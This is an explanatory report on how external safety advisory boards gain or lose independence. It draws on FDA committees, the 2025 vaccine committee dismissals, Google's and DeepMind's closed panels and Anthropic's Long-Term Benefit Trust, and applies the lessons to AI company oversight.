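# What makes external safety advisory boards independent in practice

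## What these boards do and what independence means

An external safety advisory board is a standing group of people who do not work for an organisation but advise it on the safety of what it makes, sells or approves. The organisation, called the board's host, may be a company with a product to release or a government agency with a ruling to make. The host asks for and hears the board's advice, but makes the final decision itself.

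The most closely studied boards advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines may be sold in the country. The FDA says it has 33 advisory committees. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) describes their meetings, which the law requires to be open. Medical and scientific experts from outside the agency, joined by some patient, community and industry representatives, discuss a drug and usually vote. *The FDA AdComm Reboot* (FDA Law Blog, 2026) reports that one committee voted 9 to 3 in 2026 that the trial data on deramiocel, Capricor's drug for a disease of the heart muscle, fell short of substantial evidence that it works. Like all committee votes, this one did not bind the agency.

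Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted the format. For instance, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a council of outside experts on users' well-being.

### Why hosts ask, and why they may want to steer the answer

Sometimes a host consults a board because it does not know enough itself. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviews fifteen studies. One of them, *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs* (Lavertu and Weimer, 2011), found that the FDA often consults a committee when a drug's active substance is new, when the political stakes are high or when its own staff are stretched.

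Organisations also consult boards to gain credibility. FDA officials publicly cited supportive committee votes when they authorised a COVID-19 vaccine for children and when they moved to withdraw Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The Regulatory Review's *The Benefits of Public Advisory Committees at the FDA* recounts that the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body on health policy, urged the agency to use public committees more often, partly to raise public confidence.

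Another reason to have a board is protection from blame, since a decision that outsiders endorsed is easier to defend if it goes wrong. Several of the researchers whom Forrest and colleagues reviewed think committees give the FDA "political cover". Companies have a similar motive. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson told O'Brien and Lerman, for their 2019 article on corporate ethics boards, *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, that companies worry about liability and want to show they tried their best before releasing a product. Bryson thought the effort was sincere, but Ben Wagner, another AI researcher, called much of it "ethics-washing", a show of ethics meant to keep regulation away.

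A host gains credibility and cover when its advisers approve its plan. If they object, it can end up worse off than if it had never asked, because it must drop the plan or overrule its own advisers in public. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after its advisers voted almost unanimously against it, and the decision drew strong criticism and a congressional inquiry. A host that sees this happen has reason to pick friendlier advisers, ask an easier question or skip the meeting. It also has reason to hide these choices, since a board serves the host's narrow interests best when it is compliant but appears independent, and approval from a board known to be compliant earns little credit.

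### How advisory boards differ from other overseers

The word "oversight" covers bodies with very different powers.

| Body | What it may see | What it may say | What it may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| External safety advisory board | Public information, plus what the host shares | Recommendations, in public if the rules or the host allow it | Nothing, unless a contract makes its decisions binding |
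| Board of directors | In principle anything in the company; in practice mostly what managers report | Instructions to managers, seldom in public | Almost anything, including a product release |
| Auditor | The records needed to check a stated standard | Whether the company meets that standard | Nothing directly |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal systems, staff and documents, within an agreed scope | Findings, on agreed terms of publication | Nothing directly |
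| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Public decisions and orders | Sale of the product, where the law requires approval |

Directors have powers that advisers lack. They set a company's priorities and can replace its senior executives, though many work part-time and depend on managers for information, as *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) points out. At OpenAI, a board committee called the Safety and Security Committee has the final say on releasing new models, according to CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that committee in September 2026, according to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). An outside expert on the committee can vote to hold back a model, while one on an advisory council could only recommend doing so. Directors may not use their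 powers, however. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, saw "early warning signs" that the company's nonprofit board was exercising too little oversight.

An auditor has a narrower job than an advisory board. A 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, requires developers of the most capable AI models to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). If the standard an auditor checks against is weak, a company can pass the audit and still be unsafe. An advisory board is free to point out that weakness. Embedded evaluators, outside organisations with continuing access inside an AI company, can often see far more than either auditors or advisory boards.

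Meta's Oversight Board is a corporate board that doesn't fit neatly into the table's categories, because Meta has agreed by contract to follow its decisions about particular posts on Facebook and Instagram. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board with binding powers. If Meta defied the board, the worst legal consequence would be liability for breach of contract.

### Independence and influence

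For safety advice, a board is independent to the degree that its advice would stay the same if the host wanted a different answer. It is influential to the degree that its advice changes the host's decision. Both are hard to measure because they depend on what would have happened under different conditions.

People tend to confuse a board's independence with its influence, but a host can provide one without the other. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions.

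Meta's Oversight Board is probably the closest a company has come to creating an independent board whose decisions it follows. Meta funds the board through a trust, several years in advance, and has committed to following its rulings. The FDA's advisory committee on aducanumab was also independent, but the agency did not follow its advice. A congressional inquiry later found that FDA staff had collaborated inappropriately with the manufacturer, which suggests that some in the agency hoped the committee would support the drug, but its members voted against it.

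Boards that have influence without much structural independence are easiest to find inside companies. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has an internal review committee that played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Nobody has shown that the committee's members deferred to management. But a company fully controls an internal board's membership and activities, and can disband it. In exchange, the board gets better information and closer relationships with the people who make decisions. Google picked the members of its 2019 outside council and dissolved it little more than a week later, so the council had neither structural independence nor time to influence anything.

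Barring employees from membership secures only formal independence. A member who isn't an employee may still consult for the company, hope for a second term, or read only the papers that managers selected. Temporary appointments are a less obvious way to influence a board. In *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that 658 of the 1,315 voting places at 88 FDA drug meetings went to temporary members, who joined for a particular meeting because of their expertise. All were outsiders by the formal test, but an agency could use such appointments to get a friendlier panel without dismissing anybody.

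The results do not show that it did. The majority view among temporary members matched the FDA's later action at 77 of the 88 meetings, and the majority view among permanent members matched it at 71, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Still, answering the question required counting votes, because formal status alone could not settle it.

### Measuring them

One way to test independence is to compare advisers' votes with their financial ties. Tibau and colleagues did this for 82 meetings of the FDA's cancer-drug committee between 2000 and 2014 and found no statistically significant link. Even a significant link would not by itself have shown that money changed anyone's mind, because drug companies may hire experts who already believe in their products.

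Researchers usually measure a board's influence by comparing its advice with the decisions that follow. Daval and colleagues studied 409 FDA committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. Of the 298 votes they could match to an outcome, the FDA acted in line with 262, or 88%. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covered 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found agreement in 78%.

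These figures depend on the length of the follow-up. One year after a vote against a new drug, the FDA had still not approved the drug in 58 of 66 cases. By November 2022, excluding repeat votes, it had still not approved the drug in 40 of 60. Some of the later approvals followed new evidence and did not really go against the committee's advice. Advisers voted to defer a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab until trial results came in, and the FDA approved that use once they had. Advisers also voted to wait for trial results on selinexor and olaparib, two other cancer drugs, but the FDA went ahead before the results arrived.

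Researchers can also compare behaviour before and after a rule change, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference the rule caused. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and reviews became faster. The economist Mary Olson credited the fees with a 34% cut in average review time, beyond what extra resources could explain. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues credited the additional staff, whatever the source of the money, and found that the speed-up began before the law. Forrest and colleagues report both results in their review. Anyone who compares a board's advice before and after a reform of its rules will face the same difficulty, usually with far less data.

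Agreement between advisers and an agency doesn't show that the advisers influenced it. Daval and colleagues give three possible explanations for the 88% agreement rate they found: the advisers persuaded the agency, they correctly predicted its decision, or the agency arranged the committee to favour the decision it wanted. It is also possible that two competent groups read the same trial data and reached the same conclusion.

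How often a regulator and its advisory committee agree can depend heavily on which cases staff refer. Suppose a regulator faces 100 decisions and will make each one the same way whatever the committee thinks, and the committee would agree with 70 of them. If staff refer all 100 cases, the agreement rate is 70%. If they refer only 40, choosing those where they expect the committee to agree, and are right about 36, the rate rises to 90%, even though the advice has changed no decisions in either case.

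A board's voting record can also understate its influence. If a company drops a risky plan because it expects the board to object, the board never votes on it.

This concern applies to the FDA figures. The share of newly approved drugs that had gone before a committee fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021, and Forrest and colleagues suspect that the agency may be limiting outside scrutiny on purpose. As meetings become rarer, the percentages also vary more. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the FDA went against its committees in 3 of 7 cases in 2025, compared with 16% of cases from 2020 to 2024, but seven cases are too few to establish that the agency's habits have changed.

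A host may also do what its board recommends for its own reasons. Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster when patient groups were richer and press coverage was heavier. A quick approval after a favourable committee vote might therefore be due more to patient groups than to the committee's advice.

Among the fifteen studies in the review, only Lavertu and Weimer tried to estimate the committees' influence rather than count agreement. They used decisions from 1997 to 2006 to model both the FDA's choice to consult a committee and its final ruling, controlling for other features of each application. A larger share of votes in favour still raised the chance of approval and shortened the wait. This is the best evidence that FDA committees change decisions, but the data are incomplete where it matters most, because those on the choice to consult cover only applications that the agency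 later approved.

An influential board can still give bad advice. Canen and Iaryczower (2024) used meeting transcripts to estimate how well FDA panels reach correct conclusions. They found that deliberation made the panels significantly more accurate, but changing their membership did not always help.

### Three bodies of evidence, and how far they carry over to AI

Most of the numbers come from drug-regulator panels, because the FDA has published votes and rosters for decades. Its advisers face much the same question as an AI company's board, which is whether a product is safe enough to release. Industry-funded expert committees also resemble AI boards, because a company with a stake in the answer pays for the advice. They include data monitoring committees, outside groups that see a clinical trial's results while it runs and can recommend stopping it. Corporate ethics boards, such as those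 at Google and at Axon, which makes Tasers, are the closest match, but there are few of them and the evidence is mostly case histories rather than statistics.

Differences between AI and medicine weaken the comparison. An FDA committee advises an agency that can legally stop a company from selling a drug, while an AI company's advisers mostly report to the people who built the product and want to release it. In December 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a compliance review by an independent board committee by 31 January. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

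AI boards also have less time than drug advisory committees. A drug reaches a committee after years of trials, and for drugs that received a favourable vote and were eventually approved, the FDA then took a median of 74 days to approve them. AI companies release models every few months or more often, and use new ones internally before that. Axon's first ethics board had two official meetings a year, and Google planned four for its council. A board that met this often would hear about many models after their release.

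Schuett and colleagues describe the expertise these boards need as scarce and expect most qualified people to have other commitments. Those who have the expertise have often already worked with the companies. Apollo Research, for example, had carried out several projects with OpenAI before its staff began a four-month assessment inside the company in November 2026, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A drug regulator that bars an adviser with ties to a manufacturer can usually look for another specialist in the same disease, but an AI company that barred everyone who had worked with it might struggle to fill the seats on its board.

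## How members are chosen

Even when few experts are qualified, a host can determine the board's advice before the first meeting by choosing who sits on it. If specialists disagree about whether a product is safe, a host that invites only those who think it is will get a favourable opinion. The members may all be sincere and under no pressure, but the board isn't independent, because the host could have got the opposite advice by inviting different specialists.

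### The steps of an appointment

Filling a seat involves deciding what expertise the board needs, who may nominate candidates, who checks them, who makes the final choice and who names the chair. A company can make all of these decisions itself, as Google did in 2019. The FDA shares some of them with others.

The FDA's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), require the voting members of a technical committee to know its subject and to have varied training. Each committee's charter is more specific. According to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, the charter for the committee on anaesthetics and painkillers provides for 11 core voting members, including a consumer representative. It lists anaesthesiology, pain relief, epidemiology and statistics as suitable fields. Choosing which fields to list is a way to steer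 a board. An AI company will hear about different dangers if it asks for machine-learning engineers than if it asks for child psychologists.

The FDA commissioner must publish a request for nominations at least once a year. Anyone may nominate a qualified person, including themselves. In September the FDA (2026) opened a nationwide search for scientists and consumer representatives. Before meetings, FDA staff vet members for conflicts of interest using a confidential form that the members fill in. Officials told GAO that they check no other sources, because they consider those sources unreliable or not directly relevant.

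The health secretary, the assistant secretary for health or the commissioner makes the final choice, and may appoint people from among the nominees "and from any other sources". Open nomination therefore gives these officials more names to consider but doesn't oblige them to pick any. The same officials appoint the chair.

FDA officials have less control over some of the seats reserved for particular interests. To fill a non-voting consumer seat, FDA staff put three to five nominees on a ballot and consumer organisations vote. Industry groups get 60 days to agree on a representative, and the commissioner chooses one if they fail. In June 2025, the FDA was still inviting consumer organisations to help select consumer representatives, including some voting ones (FDA, 2025).

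### The balance rule

The Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 US law on outside groups that advise the government, requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work it has to do. It also requires that the committee's advice not be "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest". The second requirement covers bias from the official who picks the advisers, but that official still picks them. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that the Act applies both requirements to committees created by the executive branch only "to the extent they are applicable", and never defines that extent.

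The law also does not specify which points of view must be balanced. A panel could include surgeons, statisticians and patients who all favour the product. GAO (2004) recommended giving agencies clearer direction on what information would help them achieve balance. Judges have disagreed about whether they can enforce the rule. In *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade*, Judge Smith (2008), writing for a federal appeals court, held that courts could not review the balance of trade advisory committees. An opinion in an earlier case, *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*, took the opposite view, on the grounds that Congress wrote the requirement to limit officials' discretion and meant people directly affected by a committee's work to have some representation on it.

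A dispute over peptides in July 2026 shows how much room the rule leaves. Peptides are short chains of amino acids. Clinics sell some of them to build muscle or heal injuries, though there is little evidence that they work. The FDA asked its standing committee on pharmacy compounding whether specialist pharmacies should be allowed to mix seven of them. Earlier versions of the committee, made up mostly of university experts, had voted against several peptide ingredients, according to ABC News' *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026). The health department under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who favours wider access, had since appointed eight new members. Six of the eight run clinics that offer peptides, according to ABC News' *FDA advisers narrowly vote to add 6 peptides to a drug compounding list* (2026). FDA scientists opposed all seven substances,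 but the committee backed six.

An FDA committee voted 8 to 6, with one abstention, in favour of BPC-157, the best-known peptide. Semuels (2026), in *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*, found that the votes in favour came largely from members who represent or advise telehealth companies. They made the reasonable argument that patients already buy peptides on a grey market and would be safer with a pharmacy. Clinic owners may well believe this, and they may see more of these patients than a professor does. But two different appointments could have reversed the result, and an official who wanted that argument to win could appoint people who already agreed with it without having to persuade anyone.

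### What a hand-picked panel's verdict is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much this kind of selection weakens an endorsement as evidence of safety. Suppose there are 100 safe products and 100 unsafe ones. A neutral panel endorses 90% of the safe products and 20% of the unsafe ones. A panel that the host picked for its friendliness endorses 98% of the safe products and 70% of the unsafe ones.

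| | Neutral panel | Hand-picked panel |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsements of safe products | 90 | 98 |
| Endorsements of unsafe products | 20 | 70 |
| Chance that an endorsed product is safe | 90 of 110, or 82% | 98 of 168, or 58% |
| Rejections of safe products | 10 | 2 |
| Rejections of unsafe products | 80 | 30 |
| Chance that a rejected product is unsafe | 80 of 90, or 89% | 30 of 32, or 94% |

An endorsement from the neutral panel raises the chance that a product is safe from 50% to 82%, while one from the hand-picked panel raises it only to 58%. If a panel were so friendly that it endorsed every product, the chance would stay at 50%, and its advice would be useless even if its members were distinguished.

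A friendly panel's rejection, unlike its approval, is stronger evidence than a neutral panel's. When the friendly panel in the example rejects a product, the product is unsafe 94% of the time, against 89% for the neutral panel, because people inclined to approve need strong evidence to refuse. By this reasoning, the compounding committee's one refusal, of a peptide called emideltide, gives the public more information than any of its six endorsements. But a host can't use this to defend hand-picking a friendly panel. The one in the example rejects only 32 products and lets through 70 of the 100 unsafe ones, while the neutral panel lets through 20.

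Secrecy about selection also hurts hosts that appoint neutral panels. Suppose the public can't tell which kind of panel a host has appointed and thinks each equally likely. On average, the two kinds endorse 94% of safe products and 45% of unsafe ones, so an endorsement raises the probability that a product is safe to about 68%. An endorsement from a panel known to be neutral would raise it to 82%, but a host can get that higher level of trust only by showing how it chose the members.

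### Google's council

Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (26 March 2019) named the eight members of the company's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council and described their credentials, but gave no criteria for selecting them. The members included Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of digital ethics; William Burns, a former diplomat; Dyan Gibbens, the head of a company working on automation in energy and defence; and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google planned to hold four meetings in 2019, starting in April, and to publish a summary of the discussions.

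*Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* (Bergen, 2019) reports that within a week one of the eight had declined the invitation and staff were circulating a petition to remove James over her positions on gay and transgender people. Nearly 2,500 employees eventually signed. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met, writing that it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

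A dozen outside experts offered explanations in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council, so we made one for you*. Some blamed careless preparation. Ellen Pao, the founder of the diversity group Project Include, thought Google should have told members who their colleagues would be. That might explain why somebody dropped out after the announcement, but not the petition, because James led a prominent think tank and Google didn't need a background check to learn her politics. Jake Metcalf, a technology ethics researcher, believed Google had wanted her for "viewpoint diversity". If so, the company knew her views and misjudged the reaction.

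A better explanation for the protest is that nobody had agreed what the members were there to represent. Google wanted "diverse perspectives" but also stressed that members spoke only for themselves. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, complained that the council had only one philosopher, and others complained that it lacked people from the groups that AI systems most often harm. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) reported that the council's subjects were to include military uses of AI and the ways AI can help authoritarian states. Technical skill doesn't settle questions like these, so members' values were bound to matter. Published selection criteria would have given Google something to defend, but they might not have been enough, since staff who thought James's views disqualified her would probably also have objected to a seat reserved for conservatives.

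The council's weak mandate seems to explain why Google closed it better than why people petitioned against it. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights organisation, argued that such a group needs authority to refuse projects, and Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme, doubted that four meetings a year could change anything. A stronger council might have provoked an even larger petition, but it would have been harder for Google to close because products would have been waiting for its decisions. Google could end the argument by closing the council because nobody relied on it yet. This interpretation rests on a single case, and most of the commentators had no inside knowledge of it.

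### The FDA's invited panels

In 2025 the FDA began to seek advice from people who held no committee seat. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, convened five of what the agency calls expert panels that year, according to GAO. Associated Press' *FDA's New Expert Panels Are Rife With Financial Conflicts and Fringe Views* (2025) describes three. The first, on talc in May, included two experts who had testified in talc lawsuits. At a panel on antidepressants in pregnancy, all but one of the experts called for the most serious type of warning label. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists called that panel "alarmingly unbalanced". The experts on a panel about hormone treatment for menopause wanted a warning removed. Most of the doctors there prescribed the hormones or had taken part in an industry campaign against the label, and nearly 80 researchers wrote to the FDA to ask for a proper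 committee meeting.

The leanings of these three panels matched the opinions of the people in charge more closely than the interests of industry. Two panels leaned against a product and one leaned in favour, so they did not share a friendliness to industry. Kennedy had long attacked antidepressants, and Makary had called hormone therapy "basically a modern-day miracle". The FDA did not disclose how it had selected the panellists.

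Makary defended the change by calling traditional committees "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted, and very expensive", according to the National Center for Health Research's *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*. He called his own panels more "spontaneous" but still "robust". A spokesperson for Kennedy did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions but said the panels were an effort to apply "rigorous, evidence-based standards". Makary had a point about the burden, since a committee meeting can run for 18 hours over several days, while the menopause panel took two hours. But a short meeting can still include people who disagree, and the agency can explain how it selected them in a single paragraph.

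FDA officials say that the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not cover the panels. A federal appeals court ruled in 1993 that the Act applies when people advise "as a group, and not as a collection of individuals", and the panellists gave separate talks and took no vote. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* that the legal scholars Joseph Daval and Aaron Kesselheim call this exploiting a loophole. Genevieve Kanter, who studies conflicts of interest at federal agencies, thinks the panels are probably unlawful but doubts that anyone has enough at stake to sue.

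The arrangement also lets the host decide what the panel advised. When the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the hormone warnings in November 2025, Makary said the change was "based on" the panel, though the agency had never asked the panel to answer a question as a group.

### Other ways to choose

Several methods take some of the choice of members away from the host. The evidence on these methods is mostly examples of existing rules, and few people have measured how well the rules work.

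Outside nomination is the most familiar method. It works poorly if the host can ignore the nominees, and the FDA's ballot for consumer seats only partly solves this because agency staff write the shortlist. Nominating groups also have their own interests. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees Frequently Tied to Pharma-Funded Groups* (Millman, 2026) summarises a study by Kanter and Toni Mankowitz of nearly 240 voting meetings of 12 FDA committees between 2013 and 2022. Nearly 40% of the meetings included a patient or consumer representative with active ties to an advocacy group that drug companies fund. In 11%, the group had received money from the company whose product was under review. The study does not show whether the ties changed any votes. Still, an AI company that asks charities or universities for names should first check which of them depend partly on its grants.

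Shared appointment lets someone who wants a different answer help choose the board. The FDA uses it for one kind of formal dispute procedure, the Public Board of Inquiry. The Code of Federal Regulations entitles the parties to the dispute to take part in selecting that board. If each side can strike out the other's most partisan candidates, the people left should be closer to neutral. An AI company's planned release has no obvious opposing party, so the company would have to give that role to somebody, such as a regulator or a consumer organisation, and accept candidates it dislikes.

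Another option is to let existing members choose new ones. This keeps managers out of later appointments, but the host usually picks the first members, who then choose people like themselves. For example, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the other members of a board that promotes watermelons nominate two candidates for the seat that represents the public. The public member may have no financial interest in the trade except as a consumer. This rule excludes growers and sellers but still allows their friends to serve.

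Drawing lots removes all discretion from the final step. The FDA uses lots only to break ties in its consumer ballots, but a host could draw a whole board from a list of qualified people, with separate draws for each specialty so that every essential skill is covered. Suppose 10 of the 40 experts on a list lean towards the host. A host that picks five members freely can fill every seat with sympathisers, but if it draws five at random, sympathisers will hold a majority about 9% of the time. That chance rises to 50% if the host pads the list until 20 of the 40 lean its way, so someone other than the host has to compile the list.

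## Who can dismiss members or close the board

A host that can't choose a board's members may still be able to dismiss them. If it dismisses those who object, even a board drawn by lot from an impartial list will drift towards the host's view. The board may drift without any dismissals, because members know the host can remove them.

### How the power works when nobody uses it

Suppose an AI company appoints a safety expert to its advisory board for a renewable one-year term. In the tenth month, she has to decide whether to advise against releasing a model. If she objects, the company can let her term run out without giving a reason, and she would lose her fee, early access to new models and the chance to influence later decisions. She might soften her wording or save her objection for a more dangerous model. Her motives could be entirely good, since she may want to stay because she thinks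 she makes the company safer.

The effect of reappointment on members' judgment is hard to detect, because outsiders see only that a member agreed with the host and got another term. Better evidence comes from the courts. In *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), the political scientists Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon found that trial judges in Pennsylvania gave longer sentences as their next election approached. Those judges had to please voters, so the study doesn't show how much a company's advisers would change their judgments. But it suggests that experienced professionals' judgment can shift as reappointment approaches.

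If board members serve "at the pleasure" of the host, it can dismiss them at any time for any reason. If they can be removed only for cause, the host needs one of the listed reasons, such as misconduct. Staggered terms end in different years, so a new chief executive or minister can't replace everyone at once. The table applies these rules to a board of 12.

| Rule | What the host can do about a critic | Time needed to replace a majority |
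|---|---|---|
| Service at the host's pleasure | Dismiss the critic | A day |
| One-year renewable terms | Decline to renew | Up to a year |
| Four-year terms, three ending each year, with removal only for cause | Wait for the term to end | Two to three years |
| Separate legal entity that picks its own members | Change the founding documents, or stop cooperating | No fixed limit |

Even removal for cause leaves room for abuse if the host decides what counts as cause. The Code of Federal Regulations lets the FDA commissioner remove a committee member for good cause, which includes frequent absence and bias that interferes with objective advice. A commissioner could easily see bias in a member who keeps voting against what the commissioner wants. The rule would protect members better if someone else judged the case. Even members with long terms may hope for a second one. Forbidding renewal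 removes that hope, but the board then regularly loses its most experienced people.

### The dismissal of the US vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on which vaccines Americans should receive and when. Its members served staggered terms of up to four years, but its rules did not require the health secretary to have cause for removing them. On 9 June 2025 the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members.

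Kennedy named eight replacements two days later. CDC staff normally spend months collecting applications and vetting candidates. Some of the new members were well-known critics of COVID-19 vaccines or of the official pandemic response. One of the eight withdrew before the first meeting, and he appointed more members over the following months.

Kennedy defended the dismissals in the Wall Street Journal, writing that persistent conflicts of interest had turned the committee into a rubber stamp, that it had never recommended against a vaccine, and that only a "clean sweep" could restore public confidence. The health department also pointed out that the previous administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, and that without dismissals the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028. Staggered terms are meant to cause this delay, but they did not delay Kennedy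 because the secretary could dismiss members at will.

The records gave little support to Kennedy's argument about conflicts. He had said that 97% of the committee's members had conflicts. The figure came from a 2009 report by the health department's inspector general, who found at least one omission in 97% of the 2007 disclosure forms from advisers across all the CDC's committees. The report also found that the CDC had overlooked or failed to resolve potential conflicts for most of those advisers, which was closer to Kennedy's point, but the report was 16 years old. Kanter and colleagues reported in the medical journal JAMA in August 2025 that the share of ACIP members declaring a conflict had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. The committee had not approved everything, either. It withdrew its recommendation for a rotavirus vaccine in 1999 and advised against a nasal flu vaccine in 2016.

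If conflicts of interest had been the main problem, Kennedy could have removed the few members who had them, or tightened the rules on when members must withdraw from a question (recusal). Instead, he dismissed everyone, including the members with no declared ties. At least two of the replacements had been paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against Merck, a vaccine maker, which gave them a financial tie to the company's opponents.

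*US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the new committee voted to downgrade the recommendations for hepatitis B vaccines for newborns and for COVID-19 vaccines generally. On 5 January 2026 the CDC went further and cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommends for children. Techdirt, a news site that is fiercely critical of Kennedy, found no indication that even his own committee had asked for this, which suggests that a host may act without waiting for advice even after replacing its advisers.

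The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy concluded that Kennedy had picked "distinctly unqualified" people and broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act's balance rule, which other judges had thought too vague to enforce. Murphy blocked 13 appointees from serving, set aside the new committee's votes and blocked the January cuts.

The government appealed only against the block on the 13 appointees. At a hearing on 6 October its lawyer argued that the order had left the committee unable to meet, because a court might block any new members too. Raymond reports that some of the appeal judges also had doubts about the order. The chief judge, David Barron, said it did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified. The court did not rule at the hearing.

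Murphy's order did not bring back the 17 dismissed members. The lawsuit undid much of what the new members had voted for, but it left the country without a working vaccine committee. The committee had not met since March, had cancelled two meetings and seemed likely to cancel a third in October. A court can protect the public from bad appointments more easily than it can restore a board that its host has emptied, so a rule against dismissal protects a board better than a right to sue afterwards, and an AI company's board usually has neither.

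### Closing a board by reorganising around it

A company that can abolish the whole board doesn't have to dismiss individual members. It may close the board even if it has no complaint about the advice.

In 2016 DeepMind set up a panel of independent reviewers for its health business, chaired by Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament. The business was building Streams, an app that warned hospital staff about patients with acute kidney injury, and had been criticized for obtaining 1.6 million patients' records from a London hospital trust. The panel was strong by the standards of corporate boards, because it published its findings every year and had a budget from DeepMind that it could use to commission audits from outside specialists.

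The reviewers used these powers. For their first report, in 2017, they commissioned a security audit, which found no serious weaknesses, and they criticised the original agreement with the hospital as unclear. In their second report, in June 2018, they pressed DeepMind Health to explain how it would make money and how it related to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and warned that the business could gain too much market power.

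In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move into Google. It said the review panel had been set up for a British business and was unlikely to suit a global one, and the panel came to an end. The reorganisation is enough to explain the closure, and there is no evidence that Google wanted to silence the reviewers. But DeepMind had promised never to link patients' data to Google's products or accounts, and the panel closed just when somebody needed to check that promise. The panel had a budget and the freedom to publish, but neither could stop a reorganisation from closing it. DeepMind could have prevented this with a contract that transferred the panel's mandate to whoever took over the Streams app.

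Twitter closed its Trust and Safety Council after the company changed owner. It had created the council in 2016 to get advice on abuse and other harms, and by late 2022 the council had about 100 member organisations and experts. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October. Three members resigned publicly in early December, saying that users' safety was getting worse. On 12 December, shortly before a scheduled meeting, Twitter dissolved the council by email, saying it was "not the best structure" for getting outside views. Like Google's short-lived council of 2019, the council had no legal existence apart from its host, so its size did not protect it.

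Members can also end a board themselves by resigning, as most of Axon's did in 2022. The threat of resignation gives advisers some power over a host that needs their reputations, but little over an owner who would rather not have the board.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A separate legal entity is meant to solve this problem, because the host can't abolish an entity it doesn't own. Meta's Oversight Board has a trust partly for this reason. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given a trust much more power.

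Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats. Its trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially on AI's risks and social effects (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). In this role the trust resembles an external safety advisory board, but it also holds a special share that lets it elect and remove most of the company's directors (Anthropic, 2026, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*). The trustees can therefore replace directors who release a model recklessly, though they can't order Anthropic to hold one back.

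According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's board chose the first five trustees, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, after a year-long search. The trustees now choose their own successors. They serve one-year terms, may be reappointed indefinitely, and must give a committee of the company's board advance notice of an appointment (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Because the other trustees decide on renewal, a trustee has no need to please managers, so the short terms are less of a weakness than they would normally be. However, a majority of trustees could quickly drop a colleague who disagreed with them.

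#### Who can override it

When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it disclosed a "failsafe" that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power over the board. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, drew attention to this provision and to another that lets the company and some groups of long-standing stockholders enforce the trust's terms. If the supermajority threshold is low, the trustees keep their power only as long as investors allow it.

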